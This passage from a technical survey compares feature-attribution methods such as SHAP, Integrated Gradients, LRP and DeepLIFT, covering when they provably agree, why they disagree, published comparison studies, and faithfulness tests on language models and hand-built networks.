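The trained model has to stay fixed during these reruns, because retraining it with a new seed produces a different function, and the explanations may change because the function did.

### When the methods have to agree

For some functions, any disagreement that survives matching must be an error, because the methods provably give the same scores.

The strongest result is for linear functions, f = c + w1x1 + … + wnxn. Ancona and colleagues showed that gradient times input, IG, epsilon-rule LRP, DeepLIFT and leave-one-out give the same attributions on a linear model with a zero baseline. The Shapley value also gives the same attributions, and methods that accept other baselines agree whenever they share one. This is because moving feature i from bᵢ to xᵢ changes the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), whatever the other features' values. Leave-one-out measures this change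 directly, and the Shapley value averages it over feature orders, but it is the same in every order. The gradient is wᵢ everywhere, so IG and gradient times the change in input also give this number. DeepLIFT and LRP do too, because they use wᵢ as their multiplier. The proof doesn't cover conditional Shapley values, which gave credit to an unused copy of a feature even though the model was linear.

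Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used this result as a check. They trained two small classifiers to detect positive and negative film reviews from sparse autoencoder features of GPT-2 Small. SHAP, IG and gradient times input ranked the features identically on the linear classifier, but on a network with one hidden layer of 32 units, the rank correlations between the methods fell to between 0.42 and 0.80. The target cannot explain the drop, because it was the logit in both cases. The baselines differed slightly, because SHAP used 100 background rows and IG used their average. This doesn't affect a linear model's explanations but can matter for a network, as the x² example shows. The SHAP scores also came from Deep SHAP, which only approximates Shapley values. The figures therefore probably overstate how much exact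 Shapley values and IG differ on that network.

For additive functions, f = g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ), Shapley values and IG agree if they use the same baseline b. Adding feature i to any coalition changes the output by gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(bᵢ), so this difference is the feature's Shapley value. IG gives the same result because the gradient for feature i depends only on xᵢ, and integrating the slope of gᵢ from bᵢ to xᵢ gives that difference. Leave-one-out agrees too, but gradient times input generally doesn't. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, f = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ at x = 1 with a zero baseline, IG and the Shapley value are both 0.993, while gradient times input is 0.034.

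The third case is a plain product of n features with a zero baseline. Let P be the product at the input. The output stays at 0 until the last feature arrives, and each feature is last in 1/n of the orders, so every Shapley value is P/n. For IG, the gradient with respect to xᵢ at the point αx is the product of the other features, αⁿ⁻¹P/xᵢ if xᵢ is not zero. Therefore

IGᵢ = xᵢ × ∫₀¹ αⁿ⁻¹ (P/xᵢ) dα = P/n

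Gradient times input gives P to every feature, for a total of nP.

Shapley values and IG agree for any sum of products in which no feature has a power above 1, whatever baseline they share. Writing each feature as its baseline value plus a change turns the function into a sum of products of changes. Each change starts from zero, so the proof above applies to each product. Both methods attribute a sum by adding the attributions of its terms, so they also agree on the whole function. They can disagree when a feature has a higher power, as in x1²x2.

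These three results provide a quick check on a surprising comparison. A logistic regression's logit is linear in the input features, so KernelSHAP and IG must agree when they explain the logit with matching baselines. None of the results applies when they explain the probability, so agreement isn't guaranteed there.

### Causes of the remaining difference

Once the settings match and the noise is small, four causes account for most of what is left.

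| Cause | How it shows | Change that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions | A feature's effect depends on the values of the others | Explain the interacting features as one group |
| Saturation | The gradient at the input is near zero, but replacing all the features changes the output a lot | Replace gradient times input or leave-one-out with IG or the Shapley value |
| Correlated features | Marginal and conditional Shapley values differ | Use one value function for both explanations, or group the correlated features |
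| Implementation | LRP or DeepLIFT scores change when someone rewrites the network without changing its outputs | Treat the rewritten operations as one step, or use IG |

Grouping features removes the effect of an interaction only if the group contains all the features involved. It also hides how credit is divided among the group's members, so it is more useful as a test than as a final explanation. If two methods agree on the group's total but not on its members, the disagreement is about how to divide a joint effect.

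The usual test for an interaction compares the effect of changing two features together with the sum of their separate effects, but it can miss an interaction. In the sigmoid example, x1 alone raises the probability by 0.684, x2 alone raises it by 0.222, and together they raise it by 0.905, which equals the sum apart from rounding. There appears to be no interaction on the full change, yet IG and the Shapley value still differ by 0.08. An interaction does appear when each feature moves only halfway. The probability is then 0.269 with x1 alone, 0.119 with x2 alone and 0.500 with both, and the joint rise is 0.159 more than the sum of the separate rises. IG's path goes through these halfway points, but KernelSHAP never runs the model there. A comparison of the two methods should therefore also test for interactions at a few intermediate points.

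LRP and DeepLIFT can disagree with other methods because of the network's activation function or the operations it uses. LRP's epsilon rule uses the ratio of a unit's output to its input. This ratio is at most 1 for a ReLU, but it is about 50 for a sigmoid unit with an input of 0.01, because the output is still about 0.5. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP then concentrated its scores on a few features and no longer resembled the other methods. They also showed that DeepLIFT can break completeness when a network multiplies two computed quantities. For ReLU(x1 − 1) × ReLU(x2) at (3, 2) with a zero baseline, the output is 4, but DeepLIFT, as they formulate it, gives 4 to each feature, for a total of 8. Checking the sums reveals this error, so it is worth doing before comparing rankings.

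IG can also be a problem for language models because its path can pass through inputs unlike any real text. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares IG from an all-zero baseline with a method that uses the gradient at the actual input. IG gave most of the credit to the first few tokens and obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the meaning. The paper attributes this partly to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to attend heavily to the first tokens regardless of their meaning. It also found that the integral was dominated by large gradients near the baseline, where the scaled-down embeddings match no real words. To check for this, an analyst can add up IG's credit separately for each part of the path. If most of it comes from the first tenth, it is worth trying a baseline of real tokens before concluding that the model relies on the opening words.

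### What the published comparisons measured

Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared LIME, IG, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep SHAP on five text datasets. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.43 for a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions, and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. Their results for SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, include these:

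| Pair of methods | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| IG and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| IG and DeepLIFT | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| LIME and IG | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.47 | 0.06 |

Neely and colleagues left the pair IG and Grad-SHAP out of their averages because the two methods are so similar, but this pair may be the most informative in the table. Grad-SHAP (also called GradientSHAP) with a single baseline uses random sampling to estimate the same scores as IG, so exact versions of the two would agree perfectly. If both methods used the same baseline, a tau as low as 0.50 on DistilBERT must come from numerical error, which probably also lowers IG's agreement with the other methods. Error in these two methods cannot explain the tau of 0.06 between LIME and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT's trouble with multiplication may be part of the reason, since attention multiplies computed quantities.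 But a BiLSTM also multiplies computed quantities, and DeepLIFT agreed well with IG on that model.

The settings did not fully match either. The methods that needed a baseline used the padding token, a filler with no meaning, while LIME masked tokens. The description of the experiments does not give the target.

Kendall's tau also exaggerates disagreement in long texts because it gives every pair of tokens the same weight, including pairs whose scores are both close to zero. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows the explanations for one film-review sentence as heat maps. Nearly all of them highlight "technically", yet the average tau is 0.01. If two explanations of a 20-token sentence agree exactly on the two tokens that matter and order the other 18 at random, their expected tau is only 0.19 (37/190). It is better to compare the scores themselves, or just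 the features whose scores clearly exceed the noise.

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into explanations that disagreed. The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tabular data, news text and images. One of the tabular datasets covered 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each and a label from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates the risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on this data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on several defendants.

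Sampling error explains little of the COMPAS result, since KernelSHAP used all 128 coalitions and IG used 1,500 steps. But Krishna and colleagues don't report the baseline or whether the target was a logit or a probability, and they compared slopes directly with contributions. The two slope methods, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, agreed strongly with each other, and so did the two contribution methods, gradient times input and IG. Each slope method disagreed strongly with each contribution method, as one would expect when comparing different quantities.

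Some of the measures also need to be compared with chance. One was the share of top-five features that two explanations have in common. With only seven features, two random rankings share 71% of their top five on average, but put only 14% of the features in the same position. Krishna and colleagues found that explanations agreed more on which features were in the top five than on their exact ranks, a pattern that chance alone would produce.

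On the news text, KernelSHAP's rank correlations with the other methods were around 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME. Sampling error is a plausible reason for the lower correlations. The average text had about 44 words, which gives about 18 trillion coalitions, and KernelSHAP used 500 samples. Krishna and colleagues chose that number because the scores changed little with more samples, but repeating the runs with different seeds would test for sampling error more directly.

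On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between IG and SmoothGrad. The researchers suggest that feature size may matter, because LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions while IG and SmoothGrad scored single pixels. But the two pairs also used different methods, and SmoothGrad measures slopes while IG measures contributions. A cleaner test would have been to add up IG's pixel scores within each of KernelSHAP's regions and compare the totals with KernelSHAP's scores.

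In a separate survey, Krishna and colleagues asked how people resolve disagreements between explanations. Of the 14 respondents who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules, such as a favourite method, and five had no way of resolving them. When shown conflicting explanations, many participants chose the method with the better-known theory or the more recent paper. One came closer to a principled answer, saying the choice depended on whether they wanted a comparison with a baseline individual or the model's behaviour near the input.

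*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead lets developers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. This can make explanations more consistent, but it does so by changing the model. All the contribution methods agree on a linear function, so a network could reduce disagreement just by becoming closer to linear. Neely and colleagues argue more generally that agreement is a poor measure of quality, since a correlation between two rankings shows only that they are similar.

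The most recent of these comparisons looks for preferences built into the methods. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on meaningless sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. No token or position carried any information about the label, so over many examples the highest-scoring token should fall evenly across positions and token types. The researchers trained each model with ten seeds and measured the distance from an even spread, where 0 means perfectly even and 1 is the maximum. These are their results for sequences of 20 punctuation marks in random order:

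| Method | Position bias, BERT | Position bias, ModernBERT | Token bias, BERT | Token bias, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradient | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Partition SHAP is a version of SHAP that works with nested groups of tokens. The "integrated gradient" in this table seems to be the average gradient without the usual multiplication by the change in input, because the study lists a multiplied version separately. That would make it a slope rather than a contribution. Kamp and colleagues ran all the methods with the default settings of the Ferret software library, so it is unclear whether the baselines and targets matched.

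In all six combinations of model and artificial dataset, the method that differed most from the others in the positions it favoured also had the largest position bias. The same held for token types in four of the six. Kamp and colleagues take this as a sign that an outlying explanation is more likely to be unreliable. But the result partly follows from how the measures are defined. If most methods spread their top scores fairly evenly, a method far from an even spread will also be far from the rest. If most methods shared a bias, the outlier could be the unbiased one. A network trained on random labels may also in fact respond more to some positions than to others, in which case the gradient would correctly reflect that.

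In their second experiment, which is easier to copy, Kamp and colleagues put three sentences in all six possible orders and trained the models to recognise whether the text described causes and effects. In the positive examples, all three sentences described them. An explanation that follows the content should score the same sentence highest wherever it appears. For BERT, the top scores leaned slightly towards whichever sentence came last. For ModernBERT's positive examples, the position bias was 0.11 with Partition SHAP but 0.01 with LIME. Someone with two conflicting explanations of a text can reorder sentences that don't depend on each other and run both methods again. If the high scores stay in the same position under only one method, that method is the more likely source of the preference. If they stay there under both, the model itself probably favours that position.

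## Testing explanations against known answers and interventions

Matching the settings can show why two explanations differ, but not which of them is right. Sarpong and Commey point out that nobody has a set of true scores to compare an attribution with. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, in three main ways:

- Removal tests replace the highest-scoring features and measure how far the output falls. They show whether a ranking picks out the features that matter under that kind of replacement.
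- Known-answer tests use a task or a network for which the researcher already knows what the output depends on. They can catch a method crediting the wrong feature, provided that the network really works as assumed.
- Internal interventions change an activation inside the network and compare the effect with the score. They show whether the scores predict what happens when someone alters the computation.

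### Removing the top-ranked features

A deletion test replaces features one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring, and averages the outputs along the way. A lower average is better because it means the output fell quickly. An insertion test starts with every feature at its replacement value and restores the highest-scoring ones first, so a higher average is better. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) explains that the two tests are closely related. For example, restoring the three highest-scoring of ten features gives the same input as replacing the seven lowest-scoring.

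Both tests need a replacement value, and changing it can reverse the result. Take f = 3x1 + x2 at the input (1, 5), where the output is 8. With a baseline of zero, IG and the Shapley value both give scores of (3, 5), so x2 ranks first. Suppose the features' averages are 0 and 4. With these averages as the baseline, both methods give (3, 1), so x1 ranks first. A deletion test then gives these results:

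| Replacement values in the test | Outputs if x2 goes first | Average | Outputs if x1 goes first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 8, 3, 0 | 3.67 | 8, 5, 0 | 4.33 |
| (0, 4) | 8, 7, 4 | 6.33 | 8, 5, 4 | 5.67 |

Each ranking wins when the test uses the same baseline as the explanation. Neither ranking is wrong, since they make different comparisons.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, proved a general version of this for linear models. If the test replaces features with zero, then gradient times input, IG and occlusion (leave-one-out for parts of an image) all get the best possible deletion score. If the test adds random noise instead, the size of the change in output depends on a feature's weight and not on its value, so plain gradients and SmoothGrad do best. They also compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 images using ResNet50, an image classifier,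 and the ranking again depended on how features were replaced.

Insertion rankings were steadier, but worryingly, this was because 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. The test starts with such an image, so it mostly favours whichever method restores something recognisable soonest. An ideal replacement would remove information while keeping the image similar to the training data, but none of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tried did both. The network even confidently classified most images made up entirely of replacement pixels.

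According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours heatmaps with a few sharp peaks, while insertion favours more spread-out ones. Because both tests use only the order of the features, they can't measure how much credit each feature deserves. IG and the Shapley value divided the credit for (x1 + x2)³ differently, but both ranked x1 first, so any deletion test would give the two explanations the same score.

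### Removal tests on language models

Deleting whole words can produce text unlike a language model's training data, so some researchers use a softer test. They rescale the scores to between 0 and 1, then keep each token with a probability equal to its score. If the output stays close to the original, the high-scoring tokens were nearly sufficient to produce it. In a companion test, they remove each token with that probability and check for a large change in the output.

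Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this procedure. Suppose one method scores four tokens 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and another scores them 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The rankings and proportions are identical, but the first method keeps two tokens on average and the second keeps one. The first method therefore has an advantage in the sufficiency test, and also in the companion test, where it removes twice as many tokens.

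To fix this, they raised each method's scores to a power chosen so that all the methods keep the same expected number of tokens, and repeated the test for a range of values of that number. On Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, they compared their own method with IG, DeepLIFT, gradient times input and several others. Their method did well when the test removed high-scoring tokens, but no method dominated when the test kept them.

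*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that IG often got low or even negative sufficiency scores on models of up to 70 billion parameters, while the paper's own method scored highest throughout. The paper used the soft tests that Huang and Chan criticise. An IG explanation with one very large score and many small ones would keep very little text after rescaling, so it could score badly even if its ranking were right.

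A removal test can also either hold the model's attention fixed or recompute it, and Huang and Chan propose doing both. Holding attention fixed measures the effect of a token's content alone, which should suit methods such as CP-LRP that treat attention weights as constants. Recomputing attention also measures how the model compensates for the missing token.

In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues score a token by comparing the probability of the model's response with and without knowledge of that token. To compute the probability without it, they average over possible replacements, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. This is leave-one-out with a conditional value function. Across six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, their method usually matched or beat five others, including LIME and GradientSHAP. But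 the comparison used only seven prompts, and its deletion test replaced tokens rather than masking them, which is closer to how their own method treats absence. They acknowledge that the results depend on how a test deletes tokens.

Repeating a test on more models does not remove this kind of bias. Jantsch and colleagues found the same ranking of methods on Llama 2, Qwen3, Mistral and other models, which suggests that the result was not peculiar to Llama 3.1. But masking tokens in the same way in every comparison can favour the same methods every time. The number of tokens removed at once also matters. In the BERT experiments by You and colleagues, even leave-one-out did poorly in a deletion test that removed tokens in blocks. Anyone running a removal test should try at least two kinds of replacement, including one that none of the methods used, and compare the results with a random ranking.

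### Networks built to follow a known rule

When a method highlights an unexpected feature, it is often unclear whether the method has failed or the network has learned a shortcut. *WOMBAT* (Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by setting the weights of 14 networks by hand. Each network passes messages between neighbouring atoms in a molecule and detects one chemical group. The networks made no mistakes on millions of real molecules. A correct explanation should therefore credit the atoms in the group and no others.

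The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random atom from the group scores higher than a random atom outside it. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. They built two versions of each network, one that outputs the largest value found at any atom and one whose output is capped at 1.

| Method | Average AUROC, largest value | Average AUROC, capped output |
|---|---|---|
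| Integrated Gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Gradient times input | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Plain gradient | 0.972 | 0.500 |

The bottom two methods fail on the capped networks because of saturation. The uncapped version causes a different problem when a molecule contains the group twice. Taking the largest value sends the gradient to only one copy, so the other gets no credit.

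#### Why IG credited the wrong atoms

IG ranked the atoms perfectly in every molecule for 11 of the 14 capped networks. On the worst of the others, it failed for about 15% of molecules. The cause was its path from the baseline to the input, as a smaller function can show. Let

f = min(1, ReLU(2x1 + 0.5x2 − 1))

At (1, 1) the output is 1. Removing x2 leaves it at 1, and x2 alone gives 0, so x2 makes no difference to any coalition and its Shapley value is 0. On IG's path from zero, both features equal α and the sum inside the ReLU is 2.5α − 1. The output rises only while α is between 0.4 and 0.8, where the gradient is (2, 0.5), so IG gives scores of (0.8, 0.2). The score for x2 is nonzero because x2 helps the output reach 1 earlier on the path, even though x1 alone would also bring it to 1.

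Something similar happened in one of the molecules, where a carbon atom outside the group was bonded to a nitrogen atom inside it. The network detected the group whether or not that carbon was there. But with every atom at about 97% of its normal strength, the nitrogen's neighbour count was close to a threshold, so a small change in the outside carbon affected the output. This effect exists only on IG's path, because real molecules don't contain fractions of atoms.

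Matuszek and colleagues then deliberately made the problem worse. They took a network that detects a carbon atom with one hydrogen, a double bond to oxygen and a single bond to another atom, and rebuilt it with extra layers that pass signals along without changing the prediction for any molecule. IG ranked the atoms perfectly in all 9,999 molecules for the original network but in only 7.6% of them for the rebuilt one, although the average AUROC was still 0.97.

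This is consistent with IG's implementation invariance because the two networks are different functions. They give the same outputs on whole atoms but differ on the fractional atoms along IG's path. Exact Shapley values computed by removing whole atoms should be the same for both networks.

#### Why Shapley sampling missed some atoms

Shapley sampling has no such path, but it has sampling error. With 100 samples, it was perfect for only two of the 14 capped networks. For one of the largest groups, it ranked every atom correctly in just 3 of 22 molecules. It performed worse on larger groups and better with more samples.

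The likely reason is that these networks need every part of the group, so in each order all the credit goes to whichever required feature is added last. If 50 features are required and the program draws 100 random orders, on average six or seven of them will never come last and will score zero, the same as a feature the network does not use.

Another network, built from a more standard kind of layer, detects a fluorine atom together with a carbon–oxygen double bond. It represents oxygen as a row of zeros, which is also how the baseline represents a missing atom, so IG and Shapley sampling both failed to credit the oxygen. Their average AUROCs were 0.71 and 0.65, respectively.

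Matuszek and colleagues warn against using their networks to rank explanation methods. Hand-built networks can show that a failure is possible and what causes it, but not how often it happens in trained networks.

### Grammar as the known answer

For a trained language model, the known answer has to come from the task. In "the keys to the cabinet are", grammar requires "are" because the subject is "keys". Arras and colleagues used about 29,000 samples from real text to test whether attribution methods pick out the verb's subject. They attributed the logit of the verb form the model preferred minus the logit of the other form, such as "are" minus "is", and counted only sentences the model got right.

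The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. ALTI-Logit divides up the logit one layer at a time while holding attention fixed.

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | Not tested | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CP-LRP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Plain gradient (size only) | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
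| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

AttnLRP clearly performed best on Llama but did worse than ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the difference. On GPT-2 Small, gradient times input did no better than random scores. The study didn't test IG or the black-box methods, so its results can't be used to choose between KernelSHAP and IG.

The results also depended on the measure. Gradient times input came first on another measure, which required positive scores for the subject and zero or negative scores for every other token. Its results were still close to random, and most other methods did worse than random. Words other than the subject can support the right verb form, so reasonable scores counted as errors on this measure.

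The answer treated as correct can be wrong. An earlier version of this test treated the first subject in a sentence as the subject of the verb in question. ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 Small, based on how highly it ranked the subject, was about 0.60 with this mistake and 0.81 with the correct subjects. Even the corrected test relies on the assumption that the model uses the subject to choose the verb form. If the model sometimes uses another clue, such as "these" before the noun, a faithful explanation would score lower for showing this.

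In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), the known answer is instead whether a model's response to a question about a passage came from the passage or from what the model learned in training. The paper tested several methods that score parts of the passage, including TokenShapley and a fast approximation of leave-one-out, on the newer Qwen3 8B and 32B models and on Llama 3 8B. It found that the methods could not tell the two sources apart.

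Part of this failure may come from how the paper converted scores into labels. For those two methods, it divided each score by the total and counted a part of the passage as used if its share was above average. Unless all the shares are equal, at least one will be above average, even if the model ignored the passage. The total before this division would be a better guide, because if the attribution is complete, a total near zero suggests that the model didn't need the passage.

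### Changing features inside GPT-2

Xie and Al-Moubayed, whose two film-review classifiers came up earlier, also compared attribution scores with the effects of changing GPT-2 Small's internal features. Their sparse autoencoder represents the activations at layer 7 with 32,768 features, and the text came from SST-2. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train the two classifiers, called probes, on the features at each sentence's last token. One probe is linear and the other has a hidden layer.
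2. Explain each probe's logit with SHAP, IG and gradient times input, and average each feature's scores over 2,000 sentences.
3. Steer the language model by increasing one feature at the last token and letting the later layers run. Record how much this changes GPT-2's logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".
4. Repeat this for 116 features that are active reasonably often, and compare the effects with the scores.

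The three methods' rankings for the hidden-layer probe, which had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another, had much less in common with the effects of steering:

| Scores | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, hidden-layer probe | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| IG, hidden-layer probe | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input, hidden-layer probe | 0.20 | −0.03 |
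| All three methods, linear probe | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.10 | 0.41* |

An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. A rank correlation of 0.28 is weak and accounts for about 8% of the variation in the ranks. None of the three attribution methods predicted whether a feature would push GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful".

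#### How much the choice of target explains

The SHAP scores explain the probe, while the effects concern GPT-2's choice of words. Xie and Al-Moubayed made this comparison deliberately, to learn which features matter to the language model. A low correlation therefore can't show that SHAP misdescribes the probe, and for the linear probe the SHAP scores are exact. The probe was right about 76% of the time, and it may rely on features that accompany positive reviews without affecting GPT-2's next word.

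This mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because the linear probe's weights partly predicted the direction of the effects, with a correlation of 0.41. The SHAP scores lost that information.

The averaging probably caused much of this loss. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the 2,000 explained sentences and its average activation in the 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples of the same data, so the difference is mostly noise. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and an average activation of 0.50 in the explained sentences. The score is 0.04 if its background average is 0.48, but −0.04 if that average is 0.52. The sign depends on which background sentences the program drew, so it would be a poor guide to direction even if the probe matched GPT-2 perfectly.

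The experiment's design may also partly explain the correlation with the size of the effects. Features with large activations tend to have larger random differences between samples, and the researchers also steered them by larger amounts. The probe's slope times the size of the step would better predict the effect of steering. The linear probe's weights are slopes, which helps explain why they predicted the direction of the effects better.

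Scores for individual sentences avoid the averaging problem. In a separate test on 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed set one feature at a time to zero, considering only features that were active in the sentence. The correlation between the individual scores and the direction of the effect was 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other, compared with −0.31 and −0.44 for the averaged scores. The individual scores did better, but their correlations were still weak. The very low p-values for the difference overstate the evidence, because all 100 sentences shared the same averaged scores and therefore the same sampling error.

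Averaged scores did better on the hidden-layer probe for the size of the effect, at 0.37 compared with 0.08. An average may show which features generally matter even when its sign is unreliable.

#### Inserted and deleted words

The last experiment used edits with a known effect on sentiment. In one set of 100 pairs, the researchers deleted the only emotional word from a sentence. In the other, they added a short clause such as "it was wonderful" to the end of a neutral sentence. They checked whether the features with high scores were the ones whose activations had changed.

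SHAP had an AUROC of 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, barely better than chance. GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions, so an insensitive measure of sentiment does not explain the gap. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

Two design choices may have contributed. First, the experiment took its features from the last token, and the inserted word was always near the end, while a deleted word could come from anywhere in the sentence. Second, deleting a word may leave the features that responded to it inactive, so their scores will tend to be small if the scores are computed for the edited sentence. To find what a deletion removed, it would be more natural to explain the original sentence with the edited one as the baseline.

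The study covers one small model, one autoencoder and one task. When the researchers repeated the steering test with random sets of 20 features, none of the correlations remained significant after correction across all the repeats. The results are a good reason not to read a probe's SHAP scores as effects on the language model, but they don't show that SHAP fails to explain the function it is given.

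### What agreement between methods is worth

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between attribution methods cannot replace a test of causal effects. Their clearest example is a linear probe, on which SHAP, IG and gradient times input had to agree. All three were equally bad at predicting direction, and the second and third methods added no information about GPT-2.

Agreement between methods is still useful evidence that the calculations worked. If KernelSHAP and IG agree closely on a nonlinear model, it is less likely that serious sampling error or too few integration steps distorted the scores. How each method divides joint effects probably also makes little difference for that prediction. But their agreement does not support the choice of target, baseline or features, because both methods take these as given.

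Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence that they are right when they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. Suppose each method ranks the wrong feature first in 10% of cases. Both will rank the same wrong feature first in at most 1% of cases if their errors are independent, but could do so in as many as 10% if the errors come from a shared baseline.

In the molecule networks, IG's errors came from fractional atoms and Shapley sampling's errors came from too few samples, so neither problem is likely to explain why an atom scores highly under both methods. But in the network that represented oxygen as zeros, both methods wrongly gave the oxygen no credit. Changing the baseline would have been a better check there than adding another method with the same baseline.

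## Stating what an explanation shows

People usually act on a sentence that someone wrote from a list of attribution scores, such as "the model relies on income", rather than on the scores themselves. Five such sentences are common, and each needs different evidence.

| Sentence | What supports it | Main assumption | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model relies on this feature" | A nonzero single-baseline or marginal Shapley value, or a nonzero IG score | The score is clearly larger than its numerical error | Change the feature alone to other realistic values |
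| "Raising it would raise the output" | The gradient, for small changes | The slope stays similar over the whole change | Run the model at the raised values |
| "A zero score means the model ignores it" | A zero score in a linear model | The feature differs from its baseline value | Vary the feature under several settings of the others |
| "This part computes the answer" | Activation patching, in part | The patch prompt differs in the relevant way | Patch in a new value and predict the new answer |
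| "This feature causes the outcome in the world" | No attribution method | A causal model of the world | An experiment or a causal study |

### "The model relies on this feature"

When computed exactly, IG scores, single-baseline Shapley values and marginal Shapley values are zero for features the model doesn't use. A nonzero score therefore shows that the output depends on the feature for at least some inputs. A nonzero conditional Shapley value doesn't show this, because conditional values can be nonzero for unused features.

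The input at which a feature affects the output may be far from the case being explained. It could be an impossible mixture of two data rows, or a point on IG's path that contains a fraction of an atom. Before writing that the model relied on income for a particular applicant, an analyst should change only that applicant's income and check whether the output changes.

The meaning of a nonzero LRP score depends on the rule. In a ReLU network, the epsilon rule equals gradient times input, so a nonzero score means that a small change in the feature would change the output. The gamma rule can give a nonzero score even when a small change would have no effect. For example, at (1, 1), the output of ReLU(2x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) is 2, and it stays at 2 as x2 varies between 0 and 2. The epsilon rule gives scores of (2, 0), but the gamma rule, with positive terms doubled as in the earlier example, gives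 about (1.33, 0.67).

### "Raising it would raise the output"

Suppose a lending model's output includes the term 4x − x², where x is the applicant's number of credit cards and appears nowhere else in the model.

| Credit cards | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the term | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

For an applicant with three cards and a baseline of none, the Shapley value and IG both give x a score of +3. The slope at x = 3 is 4 − 2x = −2. A fourth card would lower the output by 3, and closing one card would raise it by 1. The score is still correct because the output is exactly 3 higher with three cards than with none.

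The sign of a score can mislead even when the model is linear. For f = 2x at x = 3 with a baseline of 5, the score is −4, although raising x raises the output. Dividing the score by the change in x from the baseline, which is −2, gives the correct slope of 2. The same division fails in the credit card example, where it gives +1 instead of −2.

The gradient gives the correct direction of change for a small enough step, but it may give the wrong one for a large step. For example, the slope at one card is +2, but adding three more cards lowers the term from 3 to 0.

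### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that the credit-card problem affects every method that is both complete and linear. A complete method's scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baseline. With a linear method, if the model is a sum of functions that each take a single feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Marginal Shapley values and IG have both properties.

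The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and some baseline values lie outside the range that the user cares about.
- The model could be any of a rich set of functions. Inside the range these functions can behave in whatever way the user wants to test, and outside it they can bend into different straight lines. ReLU networks of moderate size are rich enough, while linear models are not.

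Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user as running a hypothesis test, with only the scores to help choose between two behaviours, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "it falls". Specificity is the lowest probability, across models where the first hypothesis is true, that the user accepts it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, across models where the second is true, that the user rejects the first. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each. By the theorem, specificity and sensitivity can't add up to more than 1, however the user reads the scores, so no reading has a better guarantee than guessing.

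The proof constructs models that differ in the behaviour of interest but receive the same score. Here is a version with one feature, at x = 3 with a baseline of 0, for a user who cares about values from 2.5 to 3.5:

| Model | From 2.5 upwards | Below 2.5 | Output at 3 | Output at 0 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | x − 3 | x − 3 | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Flat | 0 | 1.2x − 3 | 0 | −3 | +3 |
| Falling | 3 − x | 1.4x − 3 | 0 | −3 | +3 |

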